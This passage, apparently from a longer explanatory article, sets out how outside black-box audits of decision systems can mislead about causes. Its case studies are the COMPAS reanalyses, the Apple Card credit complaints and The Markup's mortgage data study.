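# Threats to validity in black-box audits: how outside observation can mislead about the causes of a system's decisions

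## What outside audits infer and how they fail

A decision system is a procedure, wholly or partly automated, that scores, selects, ranks, prices or shows things to people. Examples include a bank's loan approvals and a search engine's ordering of results. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses the word "system" more broadly, for any decision-making, such as a company's hiring, even when no machine is involved. A black-box audit is a study of a system based only on its inputs and outputs. The auditor submits applications, searches or user accounts, or collects what real people received, and infers how the system behaves without seeing its code, data or internal records.

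Most people who audit a system from outside have no other access to it. Companies keep the algorithms of most concern proprietary, and Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits* starts from this problem in outlining research into online markets, hiring sites and financial services. Academics do much of the work, but journalists do it too. The Markup, a news organisation, had a panel install a custom browser that tracked data about their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Regulators are also interested, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, reviewed the technical methods they could use to inspect online platforms, though whether black-box access is enough for such inspections is disputed. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Of these,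 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, Bandy's category for problems such as skewed search results.

Readers of outside audits often mistake evidence that outcomes differ for evidence of what causes the difference. For example, a researcher reports that a lender approves fewer women than men, and newspapers report that the lender's algorithm penalises women. Evidence of a difference can be fairly easy to collect, but showing from outside that a specific part of the system causes it is much harder and requires a study designed for that purpose.

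### From paired testers to automated accounts

Outside audits predate the software they are now used to examine. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how American civic groups, working with researchers, tested for racial discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s and used the results to press for change before statutes protected civil rights. The first sizable published study came from England, according to *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018). The Race Relations Board had engaged W. W. Daniel and his team in the late 1960s. They doubted that interviews would give them an accurate picture, so they sent out testers in threes, usually a white English applicant, a white immigrant and a black applicant, to seek the same jobs and homes.

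Economists also ran regressions on published wage data and attributed to discrimination whatever gap remained after adjusting for education, experience and similar factors. Riach and Rich's *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* explains that many people distrusted this method because the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. Sending a pair of testers to an estate agent's office at least partly avoids this problem, because the researcher has arranged in advance for them to be alike.

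The American government took up paired testing on a large scale in 1977, through the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) records that about 300 white and 300 black testers shopped in matched pairs for homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 metropolitan areas. Gaddis puts the total at 3,264 audits. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, also used matched pairs in large hiring audits in 1989 and 1990.

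Two people never differ in only one respect, but researchers have tried to match testers closely. When Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, they chose people aged 28 to 32 with similar schooling, dressed them alike, put them in similar rented cars and had them memorise answers to likely questions. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Critics of in-person testing also worried that testers who know the purpose of a study may, consciously or not, behave in ways that help prove its point, a concern the sociologist Robin Ward raised as early as 1969.

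Paper applicants have no motives. A correspondence test is an experiment that sends matched fictitious applications differing in one signal, usually a name. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the earliest known one in 1969, sending 256 applications to 128 advertised white-collar jobs in Britain and controlling even for handwriting. The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's. They answered more than 1,300 American job advertisements with four CVs each, and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. (What exactly a name signals to an employer has been a subject of argument ever since.)

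Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying this tradition over to internet platforms, and listed five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself, so this is not a black-box audit at all.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what happened to them, or collect the users' own searches and results.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends repeated queries to the platform and stores the replies.
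- In a sock puppet audit, automated accounts take the place of human testers. An automated account is one that a script operates in imitation of a user.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer human beings do the testing.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because American computer-misuse law and the platforms' terms of service put researchers who use scripts at legal risk. They also acknowledged that in user audits and scraping audits, as they describe them, researchers don't manipulate anything or assign anyone at random, so if poorer users got worse search results, many things could explain it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, so the word no longer implies an experiment, as it did in the social sciences.

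The target of audits has changed too. The housing testers of the 1970s wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no single landlord mattered much to the result. Someone who audits Google is studying a single firm. Sandvig and colleagues observe that this makes the work closer to a prosecutor's investigation than to a survey. It also makes a mistake about causes more serious, because the finding is an accusation against that firm.

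### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the causal effect of a field on a loan application by comparing the decisions the lender's system would make under different values of that field. Let Y be the decision for one applicant, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let Y(a) be the decision the system would make if somebody set the field to a and left everything else the same. If the field records which of two groups the applicant belongs to, green or blue, the applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(green) and Y(blue), and the field's effect on that applicant is the difference between them. An applicant with Y(green) = 1 and Y(blue) = 0 would be approved if labeled green and refused if labeled blue.

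Ordinarily, an applicant is judged as either green or blue, so we never see the decision the same applicant would have received with the other label. A causal claim needs a substitute for that missing decision. Comparing green applicants with blue applicants is a poor substitute if the groups also differ in other ways that matter to the lender. Such differences are called confounders. Random assignment deals with them by giving each fictitious application a label by chance, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. With matching, the auditor tries to make the groups alike by deliberately choosing similar applications.

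With software, an auditor can submit the same application twice with one field changed and come close to observing both potential outcomes, but only if the system gives the same answer to the same input, keeps no memory of the earlier submission and has not changed in the meantime. Auditors check for random variation with a noise control, a pair of identical test units whose differences show how much outputs vary when nothing relevant has changed. Drift, a change in the system's behaviour through updates or new data, is harder to rule out. If an auditor submits the green application on Monday and the blue one on Friday, the comparison may measure drift instead of the effect of the label.

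Nobody can assign a person's race at random. The National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* notes that an experimenter can vary only "apparent" race, through a name, a photograph or some other cue. Y(green) is therefore a fact about a field on a form, and interpreting it as a fact about race requires further justification.

### Three questions and one table

With this notation it is possible to separate three questions that audits often blur:

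- Does changing one input change the output?
- Do outcomes differ between groups?
- Which part of the process produced the difference?

Each question calls for its own estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, and researchers should state it before they choose a method. Discrimination law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise identical people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and the natural test for it is to change only that input. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule produces unequal results between protected groups. Finding either one does not, by itself, identify the mechanism that caused it.

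Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from the green group and 1,000 from the blue, and approves 600 of the green (60%) and 450 of the blue (45%). Chance is not a serious explanation for this gap of 15 percentage points, since the standard error (the typical size of random variation in the gap) is about 2.2 points. But at least three quite different lenders could have produced those figures from the same 2,000 people.

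Three lenders each approve 600 green applicants and 450 blue ones, but they use different rules. The first uses group membership and credit score. Scores run from 0 to 99, each group has ten applicants at every score, and the lender requires a score of at least 40 from green applicants and 55 from blue ones. The second ignores both group and score and approves everybody in the northern postcode, where 600 of the green applicants and 450 of the blue live. The third considers only income and approves everybody who earns at least £30,000, which includes 600 green applicants and 450 blue ones.

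| What the lender uses | Green approved | Blue approved | Decisions that change when only the group field is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership, through two score thresholds | 600 | 450 | 300 of 2,000 |
| Postcode | 600 | 450 | 0 |
| Income | 600 | 450 | 0 |

The last column shows the results of resubmitting every application with only the group label switched. At the lender with two thresholds, the 150 green applicants who score between 40 and 54 lose their loans, and the 150 blue applicants in the same range gain them. No results change at the other two lenders, because neither rule uses the label.

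The arithmetic behind this splits the observed gap in two. Write E(Y(blue) | green) for the approval rate that green applicants would have if the lender saw them all labelled blue. Then:

gap = [E(Y(green) | green) − E(Y(blue) | green)] + [E(Y(blue) | green) − E(Y(blue) | blue)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the label on green applicants, and the right-hand bracket is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone carried the same label. For the lender with two thresholds, the sum is (60 − 45) + (45 − 45), so the label accounts for all 15 points. For the postcode and income lenders, it is (60 − 60) + (60 − 45), so the label accounts for none. The table of approvals shows only the total, which is 15 points for all three lenders.

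Swapping the group field works well for identifying the lender that uses it, but it does not distinguish the postcode lender from the income lender. A result of zero does not show that either of those two is fair. Postcode may be standing in for group, by design or by accident. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat most audit studies as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision maker uses the sensitive trait directly. They add that Bertrand and Mullainathan held the applicant's neighbourhood constant within each pair, so the experiment probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks. To separate the two remaining lenders, an auditor would have to swap postcodes while holding income fixed, then swap incomes while holding postcode fixed. That requires guessing the right fields and being able to set them.

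The opposite error is also possible. If the two thresholds stay the same but every blue applicant's score rises by 15 points, blue scores run from 15 to 114. The lender now approves 60% of each group, and the gap disappears from the table. Yet 150 blue applicants are still denied loans that they would have received under the green label. In the formula, the 15-point effect cancels the −15-point difference in the groups' scores.

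Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran into a real version of the problem in 2012, when they studied prices on the website of Staples, the office-supplies chain. The site stored each visitor's inferred location in a cookie, and the reporters rewrote the cookie for each of some 42,000 American ZIP codes. Changing the ZIP code changed the price, and the areas with discounts were on average wealthier. But the rule that explained most of the variation was whether a competitor had a physical shop within about 20 miles. An auditor who stopped at the income pattern would have had a true disparity and the wrong mechanism. (The reporters were in effect scraping, but they set the input themselves. What matters for a causal claim is whether the auditor controls the input, whatever name the design goes by.)

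### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have a standard scheme for sorting such mistakes by which of four kinds of inference has failed. It comes from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) applies it to algorithms that learn from labelled data. The textbook defines validity as "the approximate truth of an inference", so validity belongs to a conclusion more than to a study, and the same data can support one conclusion but not another.

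A study has **internal validity** if the cause it names produced the difference it observed. A well-known study of parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero before each of the judges' food breaks, and suggested mental fatigue as the cause. Later investigators found that prisoners without a lawyer came last in each session and won much less often, which makes legal representation a confounder of the kind described above.

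A result has **external validity** if it holds for people, inputs, places and times outside the study. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's face recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the test used a confidence threshold of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting and therefore more likely to be used in practice. The two sides disagree about which users the test represents, not about whether the 28 matches occurred.

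**Construct validity** is whether what researchers varied or measured represents what their conclusion names. Hiring audits usually measure callbacks but draw conclusions about hiring. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues looked at more than 100 such audits and found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer. In those 13, they found substantial further discrimination after the callback. The same problem arises with what researchers vary. Ayres and Siegelman scripted their testers' words but did not control their accents, and defending that choice requires a view on whether accent is part of what "race" means.

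**Statistical validity** is whether the data are enough to tell a real difference from chance. If the lender in the example had received 20 applications from each group and approved 12 and 9, the rates would again be 60% and 45%, but the standard error would be about 16 points, larger than the 15-point gap.

Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. Automated accounts improve internal validity by giving auditors tight control over inputs, but they behave less like real people, and platforms try to detect them. When Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky used invented guest accounts to inquire about roughly 6,400 Airbnb listings, hosts accepted 50% of the guests with white-sounding names and 42% of those with African-American-sounding names. The researchers had planned to cover more than five cities, but Airbnb's bot detection began shutting the accounts down. Barocas, Hardt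 and Narayanan describe a worse possibility, in which a platform leaves suspected bots running but treats them differently, for instance by hiding their messages, so that the auditor is measuring how the platform handles bots.

Recruiting real users avoids this and captures real differences in behaviour between groups, but it leaves the auditor with much less control, and volunteers are rarely a representative sample. The Airbnb researchers, who used fake accounts, partly avoided this trade-off by checking their result against public data. The racial gap was much smaller among the 29% of hosts in the sample who already had at least one review from an African-American guest, which would be hard to explain if the gap were a quirk of the fake accounts. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count this as support for the study's external validity, but it seems to support internal validity at least as much,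 since it weakens the rival explanation that the experiment itself produced the gap.

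## COMPAS: a wrong assumption about age

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a family of scores that American courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed it. After an arrest, the defendant answers a questionnaire, officials fill in parts of it from criminal records, and the software computes a raw score that can take any value. The software then converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It keeps the exact calculation secret.

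In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an audit of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The article called the software "biased against blacks". A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. The reporters could not submit an invented defendant twice with only the race changed, so they used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to county criminal records.

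The charge of bias rested on two findings. One was that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about black and white defendants, which is a claim about outcomes. The other was that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, which many readers took as a claim about how the software handles race.

### Unequal error rates

ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if they had a new arrest within two years, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that they would. The results for the black and white defendants in its sample of 7,214 people were:

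| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score (the false positive rates). Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score (the false negative rates).

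Northpointe replied with a different measure. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants were later arrested again, so a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, was a separate rejoinder from outside the company.

Both sides were reading the same eight numbers correctly. In this sample 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, and that difference is enough to pull the measures apart. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of its medium and high scorers with a new arrest, and FNR and FPR its false negative and false positive rates. Then:

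FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The black defendants' figures give a false positive rate of 45%. Replacing their p with the white defendants' p, while keeping their PPV and FNR, gives 27%. So a score with the same PPV and FNR for both groups would still have produced a large gap in false positive rates. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved general versions of this conflict soon afterwards.

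The gap in error rates was therefore real, but it is weak evidence of how COMPAS works. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) showed this with a transparent rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In the Broward data, that rule has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants and a false negative rate about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps arise because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. COMPAS had gaps of about 20 points on both measures, so age alone does not fully reproduce them.

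Construct validity is also in question. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that decision makers care about from the proxy that the data record, and gives reoffending and rearrest as an example. If police arrest black offenders more readily than white ones, more of the white defendants in the "no new arrest" rows committed unrecorded crimes, and the true error rates differ from ProPublica's by an unknown amount.

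### The regression

ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to control for other differences between the groups. The regression modeled whether a defendant received a medium or high score rather than a low one. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a medium or high score (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of a low score) when one variable changes and the others stay the same.

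| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.477 | 0.069 |
| Hispanic | −0.428 | 0.128 |
| Asian | −0.254 | 0.478 |
| Native American | 1.394 | 0.766 |
| Other race | −0.826 | 0.162 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 0.076 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 | 0.099 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | 0.067 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 |
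| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 |

ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjustment for the other variables. That figure is for one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences and no new one. Based on the regression coefficients, his chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, or 1.45 times as high. For the same man with five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the figure drops to 26%. A similar regression for COMPAS's separate violent-crime score, on 4,020 people, produced a headline figure of 77%.

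The coefficient for race is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Whether race caused the higher scores is a question of internal validity, and the answer depends on whether the regression includes the right variables and gives each the right functional form. One of its variables, whether someone offends in the next two years, cannot be an input to COMPAS because it is unknown at the time of scoring. ProPublica included it to compare people whose later conduct was alike, which is reasonable when asking about fairness but makes it harder to tell what the formula uses.

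The treatment of age turned out to matter more. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, so its regression treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. The reporters had little to guide them because, according to ProPublica, Northpointe shared only the basics of its formula, on the day before publication, and withheld the specific calculations.

### Reading the age curve from the edge of a plot

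Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, at Duke University, tried to work out part of the formula. They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

violence score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

The guide prints the same letter for every weight, but the weights may differ. Apart from the two ages, each term is a subscale that Northpointe calculates from questionnaire items. Rudin and colleagues understood the guide to mean that the general recidivism score has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement, vocation and education, and substance abuse.

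Most of the questionnaire's 137 items are missing from the public data. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different critique, equivant objected that the great majority of the items concern defendants' needs and play no part in the risk score. The subscales use 26 items for the general score and 26 for the violence score. With ProPublica's files and some added probation records, the Duke researchers could compute 4 of the items for the general score and 11 for the violence score (one only in part). They had none of the 12 items on work and schooling or the 10 on substance abuse.

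An ordinary regression on so few items goes wrong if age is correlated with the missing ones, because the age coefficient then picks up part of their influence. Rudin and colleagues avoided this by looking only at the lowest scores. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points. According to the guide, the two ages are the only inputs that can reduce a score. A person with no criminal history, no trouble with work or drugs, and a first arrest at their present age should therefore have the lowest score possible for that age, and that score should reflect age and nothing else. The reasoning needs four assumptions:

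- The raw score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input.
- No input other than the two ages ever makes a negative contribution.
- At any given age, the lowest score goes to someone whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscales are all zero.
- For most ages, the data contain at least one such person.

If the guide's formula were right, the lower edge would be a straight line. It was a curve, steep for the young and flatter for the old. To describe it, Rudin and colleagues took 100 people with no visible criminal involvement whose first arrest was at their current age, and joined three line segments:

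- up to age 33.26, −0.056 × age − 0.179
- from 33.26 to 50.02, −0.032 × age − 0.963
- above 50.02, −0.021 × age − 1.541

They also tested whether differences in group size could explain the curve. The data contain far more young people than old ones, and a larger group is more likely to include extreme scores, which could by itself bend the edge. When they sampled at most 150 people of each age, the curve hardly changed. At many ages, several people on the edge had exactly the same raw score, as they would if the formula used only age.

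The fourth assumption is still open to doubt, because the data don't let outsiders check that the people on the edge had zeros for work, schooling and drugs. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers have the true formula, "so our hypotheses cannot be verified". A smaller difficulty is that current age and age at first arrest are equal for everyone used to fit the curve, so the curve may combine the effects of both. The researchers looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not find one.

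Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote them as saying that the guide's description was "clearly informal" and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin's team pointed out that the informal description was an equation. Northpointe's criticism comes close to conceding the main point, since a transformation of age would make the edge curve. It also means that an auditor who trusted the company's documentation would have got the shape wrong.

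Jackson and Mendoza's objection about criminal history was stronger. The Duke team had found only a weak link between prior charges and the scores, but Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When the team switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history as well, so the first result had probably understated how much COMPAS uses it.

### How an error about age becomes an effect of race

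The fitted curve can be set beside a straight line joining its values at 20 and 60, and beside ProPublica's bands:

| Age | Fitted curve | Straight line | ProPublica's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.30 | −1.30 | Under 25 |
| 30 | −1.86 | −1.67 | 25 to 45 |
| 40 | −2.24 | −2.05 | 25 to 45 |
| 50 | −2.56 | −2.43 | Over 45 |
| 60 | −2.80 | −2.80 | Over 45 |

At age 40, the line is too high by about 0.19. The coefficients in the journal version of the study, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), give an error of 0.23, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding. This error about age would not affect a conclusion about race if both groups had the same mix of ages.

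Suppose half of group A is 20 and half is 60, everyone in group B is 40, and the software scores them all using only the age curve. Both groups have an average age of 40, but the average score is −2.05 in group A and −2.24 in group B. An analyst fits a regression with a straight line for age and a variable for group. The line passes through group A's scores at 20 and 60 and predicts −2.05 at 40, which is 0.19 higher than the score of everyone in group B. Group is the only other variable available to account for this gap, so the regression makes belonging to group A appear to raise the score by 0.19, even though the software never used group.

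ProPublica's regression modeled the effect of age as three flat steps, which Rudin and colleagues call a poor approximation, particularly for younger people. The Duke team's preprint had said that ProPublica fitted a straight line, and the journal version corrects this. The steps can distort the result more than a line would. Between 25 and 45 the curve falls by 0.82, but the regression puts that whole range in one band and so ignores the drop. Suppose again that the software uses only age, and take an extreme case in which every black defendant is 27 and every white defendant 33, the median ages in Broward County. Everyone is then in the middle band, so the regression treats them as the same age. The curve gives −1.69 at 27 and −2.03 at 33, so a regression on the raw scores would attribute the difference of 0.34 points to race.

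The example shows that the error runs in the same direction as ProPublica's finding, but not how large it is. Real defendants are spread over all three age bands, and the age gap inside each band is probably smaller than six years. ProPublica also modelled the odds of leaving the low category, which are on a different scale from raw points. The most direct check would be to rerun the regression with the fitted curve in place of the bands and see how much of the 0.477 remains. Rudin and colleagues accept that a better age term could reduce the problem, but say this would miss their larger point, that nobody should have to guess at a formula that affects people's liberty.

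They tested race differently, by subtracting the age curve from each general score and comparing how well several statistical models predicted the remainder from criminal history and the two ages, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 points for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees, a more flexible method. The researchers concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" once age and criminal history are known.

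A small improvement in prediction can hide a difference that matters. If two groups of equal size differ by d points on average, and group is unrelated to the other variables, then adding group to a model lowers its mean squared error by d²/4. The drop from 0.573 to 0.562 therefore corresponds to a d of roughly 0.22, which equals the effect of four years of age at the young end of the curve. A dependence of that size is weak compared with the effect of age, but could still move a fair number of people from low to medium.

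Northpointe's published formula has no term for race. If the formula is complete in that respect, changing the race on a defendant's file would change no score, and any race coefficient in the regression must come from inputs that the regression models badly or omits. Age is modelled badly. The regression also omits answers about jobs, schooling and drugs, which could contribute because an omitted factor shifts the race coefficient by its own effect multiplied by its association with race. One question is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage compared with others. A formula that relies on such answers could treat black defendants worse without including race, and the Duke analysis does not rule this out.

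Rudin and colleagues showed that an ordinary feature of the COMPAS formula could produce the same pattern ProPublica found, so ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS penalises defendants for being black. Rudin and colleagues did not show, however, that the scores are free of racial bias.

### Too many reoffenders in the sample

Besides assuming the wrong functional form for age in its model, ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset, which went unnoticed for three years while researchers reused the files. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by counting defendants according to the date of their COMPAS assessment.

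ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could confirm two years without a new offence only for people assessed by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people assessed later who had no new offence, but it kept those who had one. For example, someone assessed in November 2014 stayed in the sample only if they had reoffended.

Barenstein found that the dataset wrongly included 998 reoffenders in addition to the 2,473 who belonged in it, an excess of 40%. Removing the 998 lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

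The error barely affects ProPublica's main evidence, the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rates of 45% and 23% stand because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect that group. False negative rates are calculated only from reoffenders, and they barely change because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others. The error does change measures that combine the two groups, the type of figure on which Northpointe had based its defence. ProPublica reported that 61% of all defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, but at the corrected reoffending rate, with the error rates held fixed, the share is about 52%.

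The regression sample has a reoffending rate of 45.5% and seems to contain the same surplus of reoffenders. The regression controls for reoffending, so this surplus need not distort the race coefficient much if the rest of the model is right.

ProPublica had looked for other errors itself. Some records contained misspelt names or wrong dates of birth, which attached one person's crimes to another person's score. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% were bad matches. It also released its data and code, which let outsiders find the problems with age and with the sample. By 2019 the files had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, so the surplus spread to other studies. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise the use of the files as a benchmark with little regard for how criminal justice data are produced.

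### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still drawing causal conclusions from the Broward files. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use causal inference and report that race "actually causes higher risk scores". They present this as an answer to earlier criticism of work on COMPAS, and they also divide the bias into a part that comes from the data and a part that the model adds.

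The apparent contradiction with Rudin's team may arise because the two analyses address different questions. If being black makes it harder to find work, and the questionnaire includes questions about work, then race raises the score through those answers. Rudin's team asked whether the score depends on race by any route other than age and criminal history, but could not observe the answers about work. Causal methods do not supply the missing answers, so any causal conclusion from the public files rests on an assumption about what those answers were.

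In dividing the bias, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also mistakenly call ProPublica's files the COMPAS training dataset. The files describe people whom Broward County assessed with the finished product in 2013 and 2014, and Northpointe had published a study of the score's accuracy as early as 2009. Bias in those files is therefore evidence about Broward County's records, not about the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS.

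Other work studies what happens after defendants are scored. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the same defendants to test whether factors beyond the risk score contribute to racial disparities in the time until rearrest, and warns that one county may not represent others. In *Technical Report*, Xiong and Gao (2026) estimate how much of the variation in reoffending each demographic trait explains under an assumed causal diagram. On their scale, age accounts for 0.128, race for 0.050 and sex for 0.034. Race explains more among defendants over 45 than among younger ones. Because their outcome is reoffending, these results do not directly show how COMPAS calculates a score. They also enter age in the same three bands that ProPublica used in 2016.

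## Apple Card and mortgages: factors the auditor cannot see

Rudin's team could not see what defendants had answered about work and schooling, so nobody outside the company could tell how much those answers mattered. Similarly, a bank weighs an applicant's credit history, savings and missed payments, but an outside auditor usually sees few of these. If an unseen factor is a confounder, the result is omitted-variable bias. In two well-known American cases, people with access to better records later re-examined the same questions.

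### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination and said a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife, although they shared bank accounts and credit cards. Within days the bank re-examined both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

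For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran regressions on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, though it criticised the bank for poor customer service and for leaving applicants uninformed.

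Lenders assess each applicant's own credit history, but many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. The spouses' histories usually differed. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The Apple Card also didn't allow authorised users (people who can spend on somebody else's account), so a spouse who wanted to use the card had to apply alone. When the regulator asked about individual complaints, the bank could point in every case to lawful factors such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments.

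This is much better evidence than the tweets, but outsiders cannot check it. The regulator got its data from the lender and did not publish estimates, margins of error or a full list of the characteristics it controlled for, so readers can't tell how similar the "similar" outcomes were. The regression also covered only New York. The entrepreneur said he lived in a community property state, which New York is not, so his and his wife's applications were presumably not among the 400,000.

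### Why complaints cannot show a cause

The entrepreneur's complaint showed that two people had received very different limits. To find out whether sex caused the difference, he would have needed to know what limit the bank would have offered his wife if her file had said "male". His own limit doesn't show this, because the bank based it on a different credit history. The bank's decision to raise the two women's limits doesn't show it either, since a bank facing that much bad publicity might have raised them whether or not the first limits were sound.

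A large number of complaints would not have helped much, because people choose whether to complain. Suppose 100,000 couples apply to a bank that ignores sex. Spouses' credit files differ, so in 2,000 couples one spouse gets a limit at least ten times the other's. The wife gets the lower limit in 1,000 of these couples and the husband in the other 1,000. Suppose also that news coverage has made people alert to discrimination against women, so 5% of the first group complain publicly but only 0.5% of the second. Readers would see 50 complaints about wives' lower limits and 5 about husbands', even though the bank ignores sex.

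According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, almost everyone who complained about the Apple Card did so because their earlier experience of applying for credit had led them to expect better. Women who were used to refusals had less reason to be surprised, so an auditor can learn little about them from the complaints. The regulator warned that its findings did not show that access to credit was equal.

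Complaints are still useful for deciding what to investigate. The Apple Card complaints prompted an inquiry that covered hundreds of thousands of applications, including those from all the applicants who never complained.

### The Markup's mortgage study

The Markup avoided the problem of self-selected complaints by starting from nearly complete records. Martinez, in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, describes the news organisation's 2021 study. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most American lenders must report every mortgage application they receive and what they decided. Martinez had already used these records in 2018 to report racial disparities in cities across the country. The industry answered that he had ignored three things lenders care about:

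- the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments
- the combined loan-to-value ratio, which is the total borrowed against the home as a share of its value
- the credit score.

In 2019 the government began publishing the two ratios, so The Markup tested whether they accounted for the disparities. The government still withholds credit scores, citing privacy.

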